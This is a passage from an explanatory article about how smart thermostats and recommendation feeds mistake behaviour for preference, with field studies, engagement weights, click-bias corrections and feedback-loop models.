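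Brandon and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning thermostats at random in two field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. Half were offered a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, and the rest kept what they had. About 73 per cent of the first group had it fitted, and the analysis accounts for those who did not. Over 18 months of meter readings, the thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09 per cent and increased gas use by 1.70 per cent, according to the 2024 revision of the paper. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute quotes earlier estimates of 2.3 and 4.2 per cent increases.

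Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent for electricity and 4.0 per cent for gas. The gas result is precise enough to reject the prediction. The margin of error for electricity is nearly plus or minus 4 per cent, so a small saving is still possible. However, on the 18 days when the utility asked customers to save power, homes with the new thermostats used about 4 per cent less electricity.

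Records from 372 of the homes help to explain the disappointing total. People overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Mistaken learning wasn't the cause, because users programmed the Honeywell device's schedule themselves and their overrides were temporary. When an override would save energy, the device gave users the option to make it permanent. People overrode their schedules because they felt too hot or too cold, and a more accurate model of their habits would not have prevented that.

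The experiments are still relevant to thermostats that do learn. Participants set their own schedules but overrode them more than once a day, so a single override is weak evidence that the schedule should change. Most overrides also used more energy. A thermostat that learned from all of them would probably drift towards higher energy use, though Brandon and colleagues didn't test this.

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) reports a smaller field study that comes closer to testing it. All the homes received Nest thermostats in the summer of 2014. One group programmed them by hand and a second used Nest's automatic features. A third also programmed them by hand, but received an email offering three alternative schedules, based on several weeks of sensing when people were at home. The group that received suggestions saved 4.7 per cent more energy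 than the manual group and 12.4 per cent more than the automatic group. *ThermoCoach* (Pisharoty, 2014), the thesis behind the study, reports costs for 39 homes. Compared with programmable thermostats, Nest's schedules raised the cost by 7 per cent and the suggested schedules lowered it by 5 per cent.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Labs, simulation | Constant 90th-percentile temperature | Heating −19.5%, cooling −23.1% |
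| Nest's website, 2019 | Households that had not bought a Nest | Heating −10 to −12%, cooling −15% |
| Brandon and colleagues, no schedule learning | Existing thermostats, assigned at random | Electricity −0.09%, gas +1.70%, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Pisharoty, Nest's learned schedules | Programmable thermostats | Energy cost +7% |

The last row is the most direct evidence that a learned schedule can cost more than one people write themselves, but it comes from a few dozen homes over one summer. It also doesn't show how much of the difference came from exceptions the device had stored. Many people set the dial for comfort, and a device that copies them accurately will copy that too. The savings from the suggestions also don't show that asking permission helped, because those schedules used different data and were designed to reduce waste.

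Liz, a participant in the group with suggestions, accepted a new schedule without noticing that it let the house reach 28 °C. She turned the thermostat down whenever she saw that setting, but realised that the schedule was responsible only when the researchers interviewed her. Her thermostat treated each correction as a one-off exception, even though she made it habitually. A learning thermostat might well have corrected the schedule within days.

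### Flagging exceptions

Yang and Newman propose a remedy they call exception flagging. Users could mark an unusual adjustment, and the thermostat would leave it out of the schedule while still learning from ordinary ones. The father in their study could have marked the cooler evenings as temporary when his daughter arrived. The researchers think this would be simple to program.

They doubt that better sensors would make it unnecessary. A device that recognised guests would have made fewer mistakes in that house, but some events are too rare to form a pattern, and people's preferences and routines change. They also doubt that people would put up with a special training period or regularly check what the thermostat had learned, because most people don't care enough about a thermostat and it makes many of its changes when nobody is looking.

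Users may not know an action is exceptional when they take it. One participant kept an iPad by the bed so that he could turn up the heat if he woke up freezing. At that moment he wanted to be warm, and he could hardly be expected to predict what he would want the following night. The father knew why he was turning the temperature down, but he might not have known how long his daughter would stay, or whether the rest of the family would come to like a cooler house. The person at the dial may also not know about the flag, since Yang and Newman found that other household members often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat.

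People may find it easier to recognise an exception afterwards, as with Spotify's control for excluding past plays. But the researchers couldn't say when or how a thermostat should ask people to review old settings. Asking after every adjustment would annoy people, while a monthly list would require them to remember why they had turned a dial three weeks earlier.

Some people label their reasons without being asked. The Ecobee households invented 514 schedule names, including "yoga", "movie time" and "puppy", and about a third of the homes used at least one custom name. The names were also related to how people ran their systems. Hours under schedules named after pets had about six minutes more heating than the analysis would otherwise predict, though there were only two such names. Still, these labels mostly describe occasions that people expect to repeat. Someone who sets up a "yoga" schedule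 has already separated yoga from the rest of the day, which is harder to do for an unexpected guest.

The fourth-generation Nest gives users a chance to object later, when the device is about to change the schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes three modes. In Automatic mode the thermostat changes the schedule and notifies the user, in Suggestions mode it proposes changes for the user to accept or reject, and in Off mode it leaves the schedule unchanged. Besides temperature adjustments, Smart Schedule can use phone location and motion to change the timing of sleep temperatures or add energy-saving ones. A message also appears when the device is learning from an adjustment. This resembles another of Yang and Newman's proposals, to explain the system in small pieces while people are using it for something else.

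Suggestions mode would have suited the father well. He could have turned the temperature down without predicting anything, then rejected the proposed change after his daughter left. The mode also keeps the thermostat from rewriting the schedule just because nobody touched the dial. But it adds another notification to deal with. In the 2014 field study, five of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted none of them. Some found the proposed temperatures too warm, which is a good reason to refuse, but two people had been too busy, and one of them didn't remember the email.

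Users can also reset what Smart Schedule has learned, which Google recommends for people whose schedule or routine has changed significantly. A reset permanently erases all the learned temperature preferences, including the useful ones, so it would be a drastic way to correct what the thermostat learned from a weekend visit.

The new model also reverses Nest's earlier decision to start with a blank schedule. Google's *9 new things about the Nest Learning Thermostat* describes a ready-made schedule that adapts to the household over time, which Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat* describes as optional. Nest Labs defended the blank schedule in 2014 by pointing to its early trials, in which people who began with a default turned the dial too far in resisting it, and the device learned schedules that wasted more energy than if it had started with none. An owner who dislikes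 today's default could produce the same exaggerated signals, although in Suggestions mode they can refuse the resulting schedule.

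## When attention is read as preference

A learning thermostat can count a household's inactivity as satisfaction. Feeds rely on the opposite inference, that people who watch and react a lot are getting what they want. The argument has three steps:

1. People choose what they want.
2. Engagement records what they choose.
3. So a feed that produces more engagement gives people more of what they want.

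Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are implied by people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report, for instance in a survey. The two often agree. In Mineo's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein welcomes recommendations of new books on constitutional law and wants to see nothing about hockey, and a system could learn both from his clicks. Inferring preferences from behaviour fails when people watch or react for a reason other than wanting more of the same, which makes the signal a case of wrong motive.

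### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, dispute the first premise with an example. A party guest eats nearly all of a bowl of crisps within reach. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

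Their model puts two selves in one user. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing roughly how long the impulsive self will keep it there. The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

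- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it is ready to leave, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. This gives:

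average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second result would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, they come out as follows:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that made its content steadily more moreish would see sessions double in length, and then the user would suddenly quit. But sessions can also get longer because the content has improved. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9 (about 0.89), the platform again sees the user view nine items, but welfare is 9 instead of 1.

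Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. Welfare then peaks at about 6.5, when the user views about 6.2 items. A platform that maximises session length would extend the session to 14.5 items, where welfare is back to zero.

The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, not exploit them, but it goes wrong because it can measure the length of a session and not its value to the user. The model can't show how often this happens on real platforms. It also assumes that what users want on reflection is what they really want. Someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and enjoyed an hour of silly videos might disagree.

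### Clicks made in a hurry

People often click with hardly any thought, but the second premise treats engagement as a record of choices. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether hasty behaviour makes worse training data. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list that showed each film with the name of a stranger who recommended it. The researchers chose names that suggested a race and a gender, and assigned them at random. Some participants had 15 minutes and could take their time, while others had five minutes and watched a clock count down in milliseconds.

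People tended to favour films recommended by someone from their own group. They had about an 18 per cent chance of picking a film recommended by an outsider, and the chance for a film recommended by someone in their own group was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had plenty of time and 3.1 points higher when they were in a hurry. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films from the person's own group 2.7 places above the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

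A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The algorithm that learned from hurried choices again showed more favouritism (3.3 places against 1.9), but the men's own favouritism was under one percentage point in both conditions and not distinguishable from zero in either. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many people, so a pattern too faint to detect in individual choices can show up clearly in a ranking. That may be true, but if hurrying had no visible effect on the men, it is hard to be sure it caused the difference between the algorithms.

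The researchers also asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens and look at the first 60 posts in their News Feed. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. The feed tended to rank the posts they wanted to see above the others. But among posts that users rated equally, it ranked those by friends of their own race higher. The researchers detected no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, and people reported giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. The researchers found the same pattern in India with Hindus and Muslims. These results fit the theory, though the feed and the friend suggestions also differ in many other ways.

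### Facebook's angry face

People can also engage deliberately and mean something other than "show me more". In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses leaked company documents to trace how much each reaction counted in the ranking formula.

| Date | Weight, compared with one like |
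|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for every reaction |
| 2018 | 4 for every reaction |
| 2020 | 1.5 for every reaction |
| September 2020 | 0 for angry, 2 for love |

Facebook reasoned that a reaction indicates a stronger response than a like because it takes an extra step. The company also worried that people were posting and talking to each other less, and wanted to encourage them. But a strong response may be hostile. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once publicly suggested using the angry face to show dislike, but the ranking system treated that reaction as a reason to show the user more posts of the same kind.

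Before the problem was clear, one employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Managers still rejected a proposal to give the reactions different weights, partly because they did not want to judge some emotions as better than others.

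After Facebook finally cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Activity may have held up partly because people seldom used the reaction. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so Facebook could ignore it without losing much information about what people enjoyed. The same overhaul stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed.

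The heavy weights were part of a larger change in 2018 that favoured "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal test in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Giving the angry face a heavy weight clearly misread users' motives, but users' own reports don't show that the redesign as a whole made them unhappy.

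### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion by asking people about their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed and covered the screen so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

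This second set matters because people may see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts. Comparing the two feeds shows what the ranking adds to their choice of whom to follow.

Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and whether reading it had changed how they felt about that side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

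The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied among the chronological tweets. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
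| Anger felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the argument. Users preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked to the newest tweets, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. But the preference was tiny, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. That extra time is therefore poor evidence that they were getting much more of what they wanted.

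Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they selected the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement-based one. However, the drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed, and fewer tweets came from that side.

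So people may ask for a feed that agrees with them. The researchers partly remedied this by picking the least hostile tweet when several had equal ratings, which greatly reduced the extra hostility without adding more content from the reader's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

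The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a row is not much like ordinary scrolling. The study also covers only a single moment for each feed. Over a longer period, the algorithm influences whom people follow, and so also affects the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds would miss this effect.

### Stated values and alternative feeds on X

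A later audit looked at users' broad values instead of their opinions about single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked how much they cared about values such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each user.

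Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict slightly with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.20) and a very weak positive one for Republicans (0.04).

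The explanation may lie in what each kind of engagement means. The table shows how well the posts that people engaged with matched their stated values:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X's 2023 code gave replies up to 27 times the weight of likes, and its August 2026 weights gave them ten times. If a system counts an argument as a sign of interest, it may show the person more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test. Their evidence on replies is also limited, since replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement and the analysis of values covered 961 actions in total.

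Content that doesn't match someone's values may still be what they want to see. A person who cares deeply about honesty may want to read every detail of a fraud trial.

Researchers have begun to test feeds that follow people's values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a study in which 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one in the platform's engagement order and one ranked by a value they held, and said which contained more of that value. This tests whether people can recognise the difference, but leaves open whether they would be happier with the new feed after a month.

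Longer field experiments have changed real feeds, but to match the researchers' idea of better content rather than each user's stated preferences. The Decoder reports one on 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. Filtering out posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility made people feel less negative about the opposing party, and amplifying them made people feel more negative. A larger trial randomly assigned 9,386 people on three platforms to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 presidential election. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's paper on the trial, gives the result in its title. A platform can evidently change what it shows quite a lot and still keep people's attention, so high engagement doesn't show which feed they want.

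### Why platforms don't just ask

Stated preferences have weaknesses too. People may describe the person they would like to be, and ask for documentaries they never watch. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because what people say may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the researcher hopes to hear.

Surveys also cover only a tiny fraction of what a platform shows, so the platform trains a model to predict how people would have answered about the rest. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues draws on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. A platform that used such predictions in place of its plentiful data on attention would have only a weak estimate of what people prefer.

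The wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants found that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people seldom choose anything below four. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly flattering options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question it can use to justify a change it already wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

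Surveys can supply information that engagement can't. A platform can survey a random selection of its users, whereas most engagement comes from a small minority of users. It can also ask people why they engaged with something. If someone likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony, the like alone doesn't show whether they care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

Platforms use more than engagement. Writers in Lawfare who have long worked in and studied large platforms object that critics who focus on engagement alone miss how complex these systems are. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. YouTube predicts survey answers for all its users. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

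Most platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item without regard to who is viewing it. YouTube, for example, tries to identify sensationalist tabloid videos. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest as explaining that it uses such signals because ranking by engagement alone can bring up the "car crash we can't look away from". A quality score can lower the ranking of such content without anyone working out why people looked at it. But the score reflects the judgement of the company or its raters, who may consider something trashy that a user sincerely wants. Milli and colleagues acknowledge all these additions and still find that engagement dominates ranking decisions.

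### Whether people come back

Platforms have a better defence of engagement than the length of a session. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that they rank this way because it increases retention, meaning that people keep using the service over the long run. Companies at the workshop reported private experiments, some lasting years, in which people with chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. Cunningham and colleagues also collect results that have become public, which mostly measure activity and not retention itself:

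| Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook, partly chronological | Time spent down 3% after 10 days and still falling |
| Facebook and Instagram in 2020, partly chronological | Time spent down 20% and 10% over three months |
| Twitter, chronological since 2016 | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |
| Facebook, fewer quality scores | Views up about 0.4% after a month, activity lower after two years |
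| YouTube, "trashy" videos ranked lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, higher than in a comparison group after three months |

The first three rows support ranked feeds, but those feeds already included quality scores and other rules, so the benefit can't all be attributed to engagement. A chronological feed also doesn't always show more reliable content. In the 2020 experiment, it increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram.

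The last two rows show how a short test can mislead. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test of that length would have favoured clickbait on Facebook and tabloid videos on YouTube, although both seem to have reduced activity in the long run.

Evidence on surveys and retention is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of a link. Asking people directly whether they are satisfied with a platform is seldom conclusive, because most ranking changes affect the answers too little to detect.

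Retention is better evidence of what people want than time spent, at least in the two-selves model, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. In the earlier example, the user whose feed had a moreishness of 0.8 would keep returning for a welfare of 1, even though the same feed with no moreishness would have given them 5.

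## Skewed data and feedback loops

People can react only to the items a feed shows them, and they react mostly to those it shows first. The log of their reactions therefore depends on their exposure, meaning which of the available items they saw. Even if every click showed exactly what a person liked, the data would be skewed, with some items over-represented.

The effect of an item's position in a list is easier to notice than to measure. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to save a job as a favourite when it was sixteenth in the list than when it was first. The platform may have put better jobs at the top, which would explain some of the gap. Random ordering removes this explanation. In randomised data on one hotel, reported in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*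 (2025), the hotel got clearly more clicks in first and third place than its average across all positions.

### Dividing clicks by the chance of being noticed

Suppose an online shop shows 1,000 visitors two equally appealing mugs, one at the top of the page and the other further down. Each mug would get a click from one in ten of the people who notice it.

| | Top mug | Lower mug |
|---|---|---|
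| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a visitor notices it | 80% | 20% |
| Clicks | 80 | 20 |
| Clicks divided by that chance | 100 | 100 |

A model trained on the raw clicks would treat the top mug as four times more popular than the other. Dividing each mug's clicks by its chance of being noticed gives 100 for both, the number of clicks each would have received if everyone had noticed it.

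Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this idea into a method for training search engines. Their basic model splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(noticed at that position) × P(relevant to the user)

In training, each click counts as 1 divided by the probability that a person notices the item. People notice the top mug 80% of the time, so a click on it counts as 1.25. They notice the lower mug 20% of the time, so the log contains a fifth of the clicks it would if everyone noticed it, and each click counts as 5 to make up for this. The researchers estimated these probabilities in a small pilot experiment by moving lower results to the top at random. The method substantially improved results on a working search engine.

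It also avoids a flaw in an older shortcut, which treated a click on the third result as a sign that the user preferred it to the two above. That is often true, but these comparisons can only favour lower results over higher ones, so systems trained on them tend to reverse the ranking.

### Where the correction breaks down

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) sets out three conditions that the correction depends on. The two-step model has to be true, the company has to know each item's chance of being noticed, and none of those chances can be zero.

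Dividing an item's clicks by its chance of being noticed gives no estimate of its appeal if the system never shows it, because both numbers are zero. The estimate is also unreliable when the chance is very small, because a single accidental click on a result that people notice one time in a thousand counts as 1,000 clicks.

The chances can be impossible to work out if items never change places. Counts of 80 and 20 could equally come from two equally attractive mugs in unequal positions or from equal positions with one mug four times as attractive. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines this problem in a common type of ranking model and suggests that it explains some earlier failures to separate position from appeal.

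The two-step model also leaves out trust in the ranking, which leads people to click on some top results that don't suit them. Suppose 800 visitors notice the top mug, 80 of them want it, and 5 per cent of the other 720 click anyway. The mug gets 116 clicks, and dividing by 0.8 gives 145, so it still looks more popular than its equal.

Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no set of weights can correct this in general. Dividing by 1.16 would give this mug the right answer of 100. But a jug that half the visitors want would get 420 clicks in the same place, and dividing by 1.16 would give 362 instead of 500. Their solution is to subtract before dividing. In this example, even a product that nobody wants gets 40 clicks at the top, and wanting the product raises a visitor's chance of clicking by 0.76:

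- Mug: (116 − 40) / 0.76 = 100
- Jug: (420 − 40) / 0.76 = 500

The company now has to estimate trust as well as attention. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly tested such corrections on simulated clicks. One method that worked on simulated clicks did less well on real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

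A system can also influence what people report about an item after they have tried it. In an early experiment, *Is seeing believing?* (2003), users tended to shift their ratings toward the prediction shown on screen, whether or not it was accurate.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, also found that the displayed rating acted as an anchor when people rated television programmes straight after watching them. Viewers' own ratings shifted roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved the displayed rating. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating a number they had seen.

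Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but gives it three and a half after seeing a predicted rating of four. The prediction was a full star too high, but the logged error is only half a star. The system therefore looks more accurate than it is, and the next training run corrects it by less than it should.

Dividing by exposure can't correct this, because the rating is in the log but has the wrong value. The system credits the programme with half a star that the system's own display produced, so the signal is mis-attributed. Adomavicius and colleagues later named this fault "preference pollution" and distinguished it from unrepresentative data.

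*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by the same group, reports that showing predicted ratings graphically biased users' ratings less than showing them as numbers, though no design removed the bias. Showing no predictions may be better. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* reports three further experiments, which found no discernible bias when people saw only a list of recommended items.

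### How a loop differs from skew

Skew is a property of the data, whereas a feedback loop is a process that runs over several rounds of learning. If the shop trains a model on its mug clicks only once, the data are skewed but there is no loop. The loop begins when the shop keeps the first mug at the top because of its 80 clicks, collects another 80, and trains on those too.

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) explain that ordinary training pools the records from every round of recommendations as if the rounds were independent. But each round's recommendations depend on users' earlier reactions, so the pooled estimate of what people like is biased unless the recommendations were completely random.

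A feedback loop amplifies an error when a bad recommendation produces evidence in its own favour, or keeps the system from collecting evidence against it. Otherwise, the loop can correct the error. In the earlier simulation of nappy adverts, the click rate recovered after a day because the failed adverts produced new log data that corrected the model.

### Two topics in an urn

A feedback loop can also make someone appear to prefer one topic purely by chance. Suppose Maria likes cooking and gardening videos equally. The app starts with one click recorded for each topic, then picks the topic of each new video at random, in proportion to past clicks. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she clicks on every video. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same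 colour.

The first video is about cooking with probability 1/2. If it is, cooking leads by two clicks to one, and the second video is about cooking with probability 2/3. After two videos, the possibilities are:

- Two cooking videos: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- Two gardening videos: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- One of each, in either order: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3

More generally, after n videos, every count of cooking videos from 0 to n is equally likely. Any particular order with k cooking videos has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k.

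In the long run, cooking's share of the videos settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. There is a 50 per cent chance that one topic ends up with more than three-quarters of the videos, and a 20 per cent chance that one has more than nine-tenths.

If Maria's feed settles at 85 per cent cooking, her record will look like strong evidence that she likes cooking, because it is stable from month to month and predicts her clicks well. But it mostly reflects the first few draws. Another person with the same tastes might settle at 30 per cent. Across a million such people the average would be about 50 per cent, and the company could easily mistake the spread for differences in taste.

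Luck matters less when the system starts with more data. If it started with ten clicks on each topic, the final share would fall between 29 and 71 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. With 500 on each, the range would narrow to 47 to 53 per cent.

The app could avoid the mistake by counting showings as well as clicks. Maria clicks on every video she is shown, of either kind, so the two click rates are equal and give no evidence of a preference.

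Now suppose the app always shows the topic with the most clicks. A coin toss decides the topic of the first video, and every later video is on the same topic. That topic's final share is always 100 per cent, and comparing click rates no longer helps because the app never shows the other topic.

This app can even miss a real preference. Suppose Maria would click on 60 per cent of gardening videos and only 30 per cent of cooking ones. If her first click is on a cooking video, the app will never show her gardening again. The proportional app would eventually detect her preference for gardening, but it would then exaggerate it, pushing gardening's share towards 100 per cent although she is only twice as likely to click on it.

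The same kind of loop can change who uses a platform. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this a sampling feedback loop and simulates it on a platform that starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The probability that a newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. The second group started slightly larger but ended up with only 8.9 per cent of the users. If users only joined and never left, the shares would almost never move that far, so the simulation presumably also removes users. The paper notes that there was no initial bias against the second group for the loop to amplify.

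### When interest itself runs away

In the urn example, Maria's tastes stay the same while the app's record of them changes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let the interest itself change and ask when it becomes extreme. They represent a person's interest in an item at time t as a number, μ(t), positive for liking and negative for disliking. The interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting value eventually exceeds any limit, even if it sometimes moves back in between. It is strongly degenerate if, for any limit, the distance eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

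Their conditions apply to an item that the system keeps showing for ever:

- Weak degeneracy occurs if the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold, and some chance of falling when it is below.
- Strong degeneracy also requires that no single step exceeds a fixed size, and that the average step moves further from zero by at least some fixed amount once the interest is strong enough in either direction.

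A simple simulated user shows how this happens. Each click raises the user's interest, μ, by δ, each showing without a click lowers it by δ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). When μ is 1, the chance is 73 per cent, so μ changes on average by 0.73δ − 0.27δ, or +0.46δ. When μ is −1, the average change is −0.46δ. Positive interest therefore tends to grow because it makes clicks more likely, and negative interest tends to fall further because it makes them less likely.

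Jiang and colleagues call their conditions for degeneracy mild. The condition for weak degeneracy is loose, because a taste that nearly always returns to normal can meet it if nothing limits its rare extremes. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people usually mean by runaway behaviour, but its conditions fail if people get bored with things they have come to like very much. Experiments on people would be needed to find out whether real tastes change in this way.

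For users who do behave like this, a more accurate system makes their interests become extreme faster. Jiang and colleagues simulated five ways of choosing items for 5,000 steps and averaged 30 runs. Interests became extreme fastest when the system had data on which items reinforced themselves most quickly, and next fastest when it had exact data on the person's current interests. Two standard methods that learn from clicks while also trying uncertain items were slower. Random choice was slowest, but interests still became extreme. The system could prevent this by limiting how often it shows each item, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

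### Simulated users who grow alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 people whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each person chose one item based on their own tastes and the item's place in the list of recommendations. Tenth place gave an item about 16 per cent of the weight that first place did. The researchers compared four common types of algorithm with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on people's true tastes.

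Similar people should often choose the same things, so some overlap is desirable. Chaney and colleagues measured how much more overlap there was than under ideal recommendations. When an algorithm trained only once, the excess was small and soon faded. When it retrained at every step, the excess kept growing without a matching gain in the value people got from their choices. People who got less value tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour. The researchers suggest that the loop may be worst for people whose tastes the model represents poorly.

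Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) studied such a minority more closely in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. The minority was women, who made up 28 per cent of the users and gave 25 per cent of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked from the lists, and the researchers added these choices to the data.

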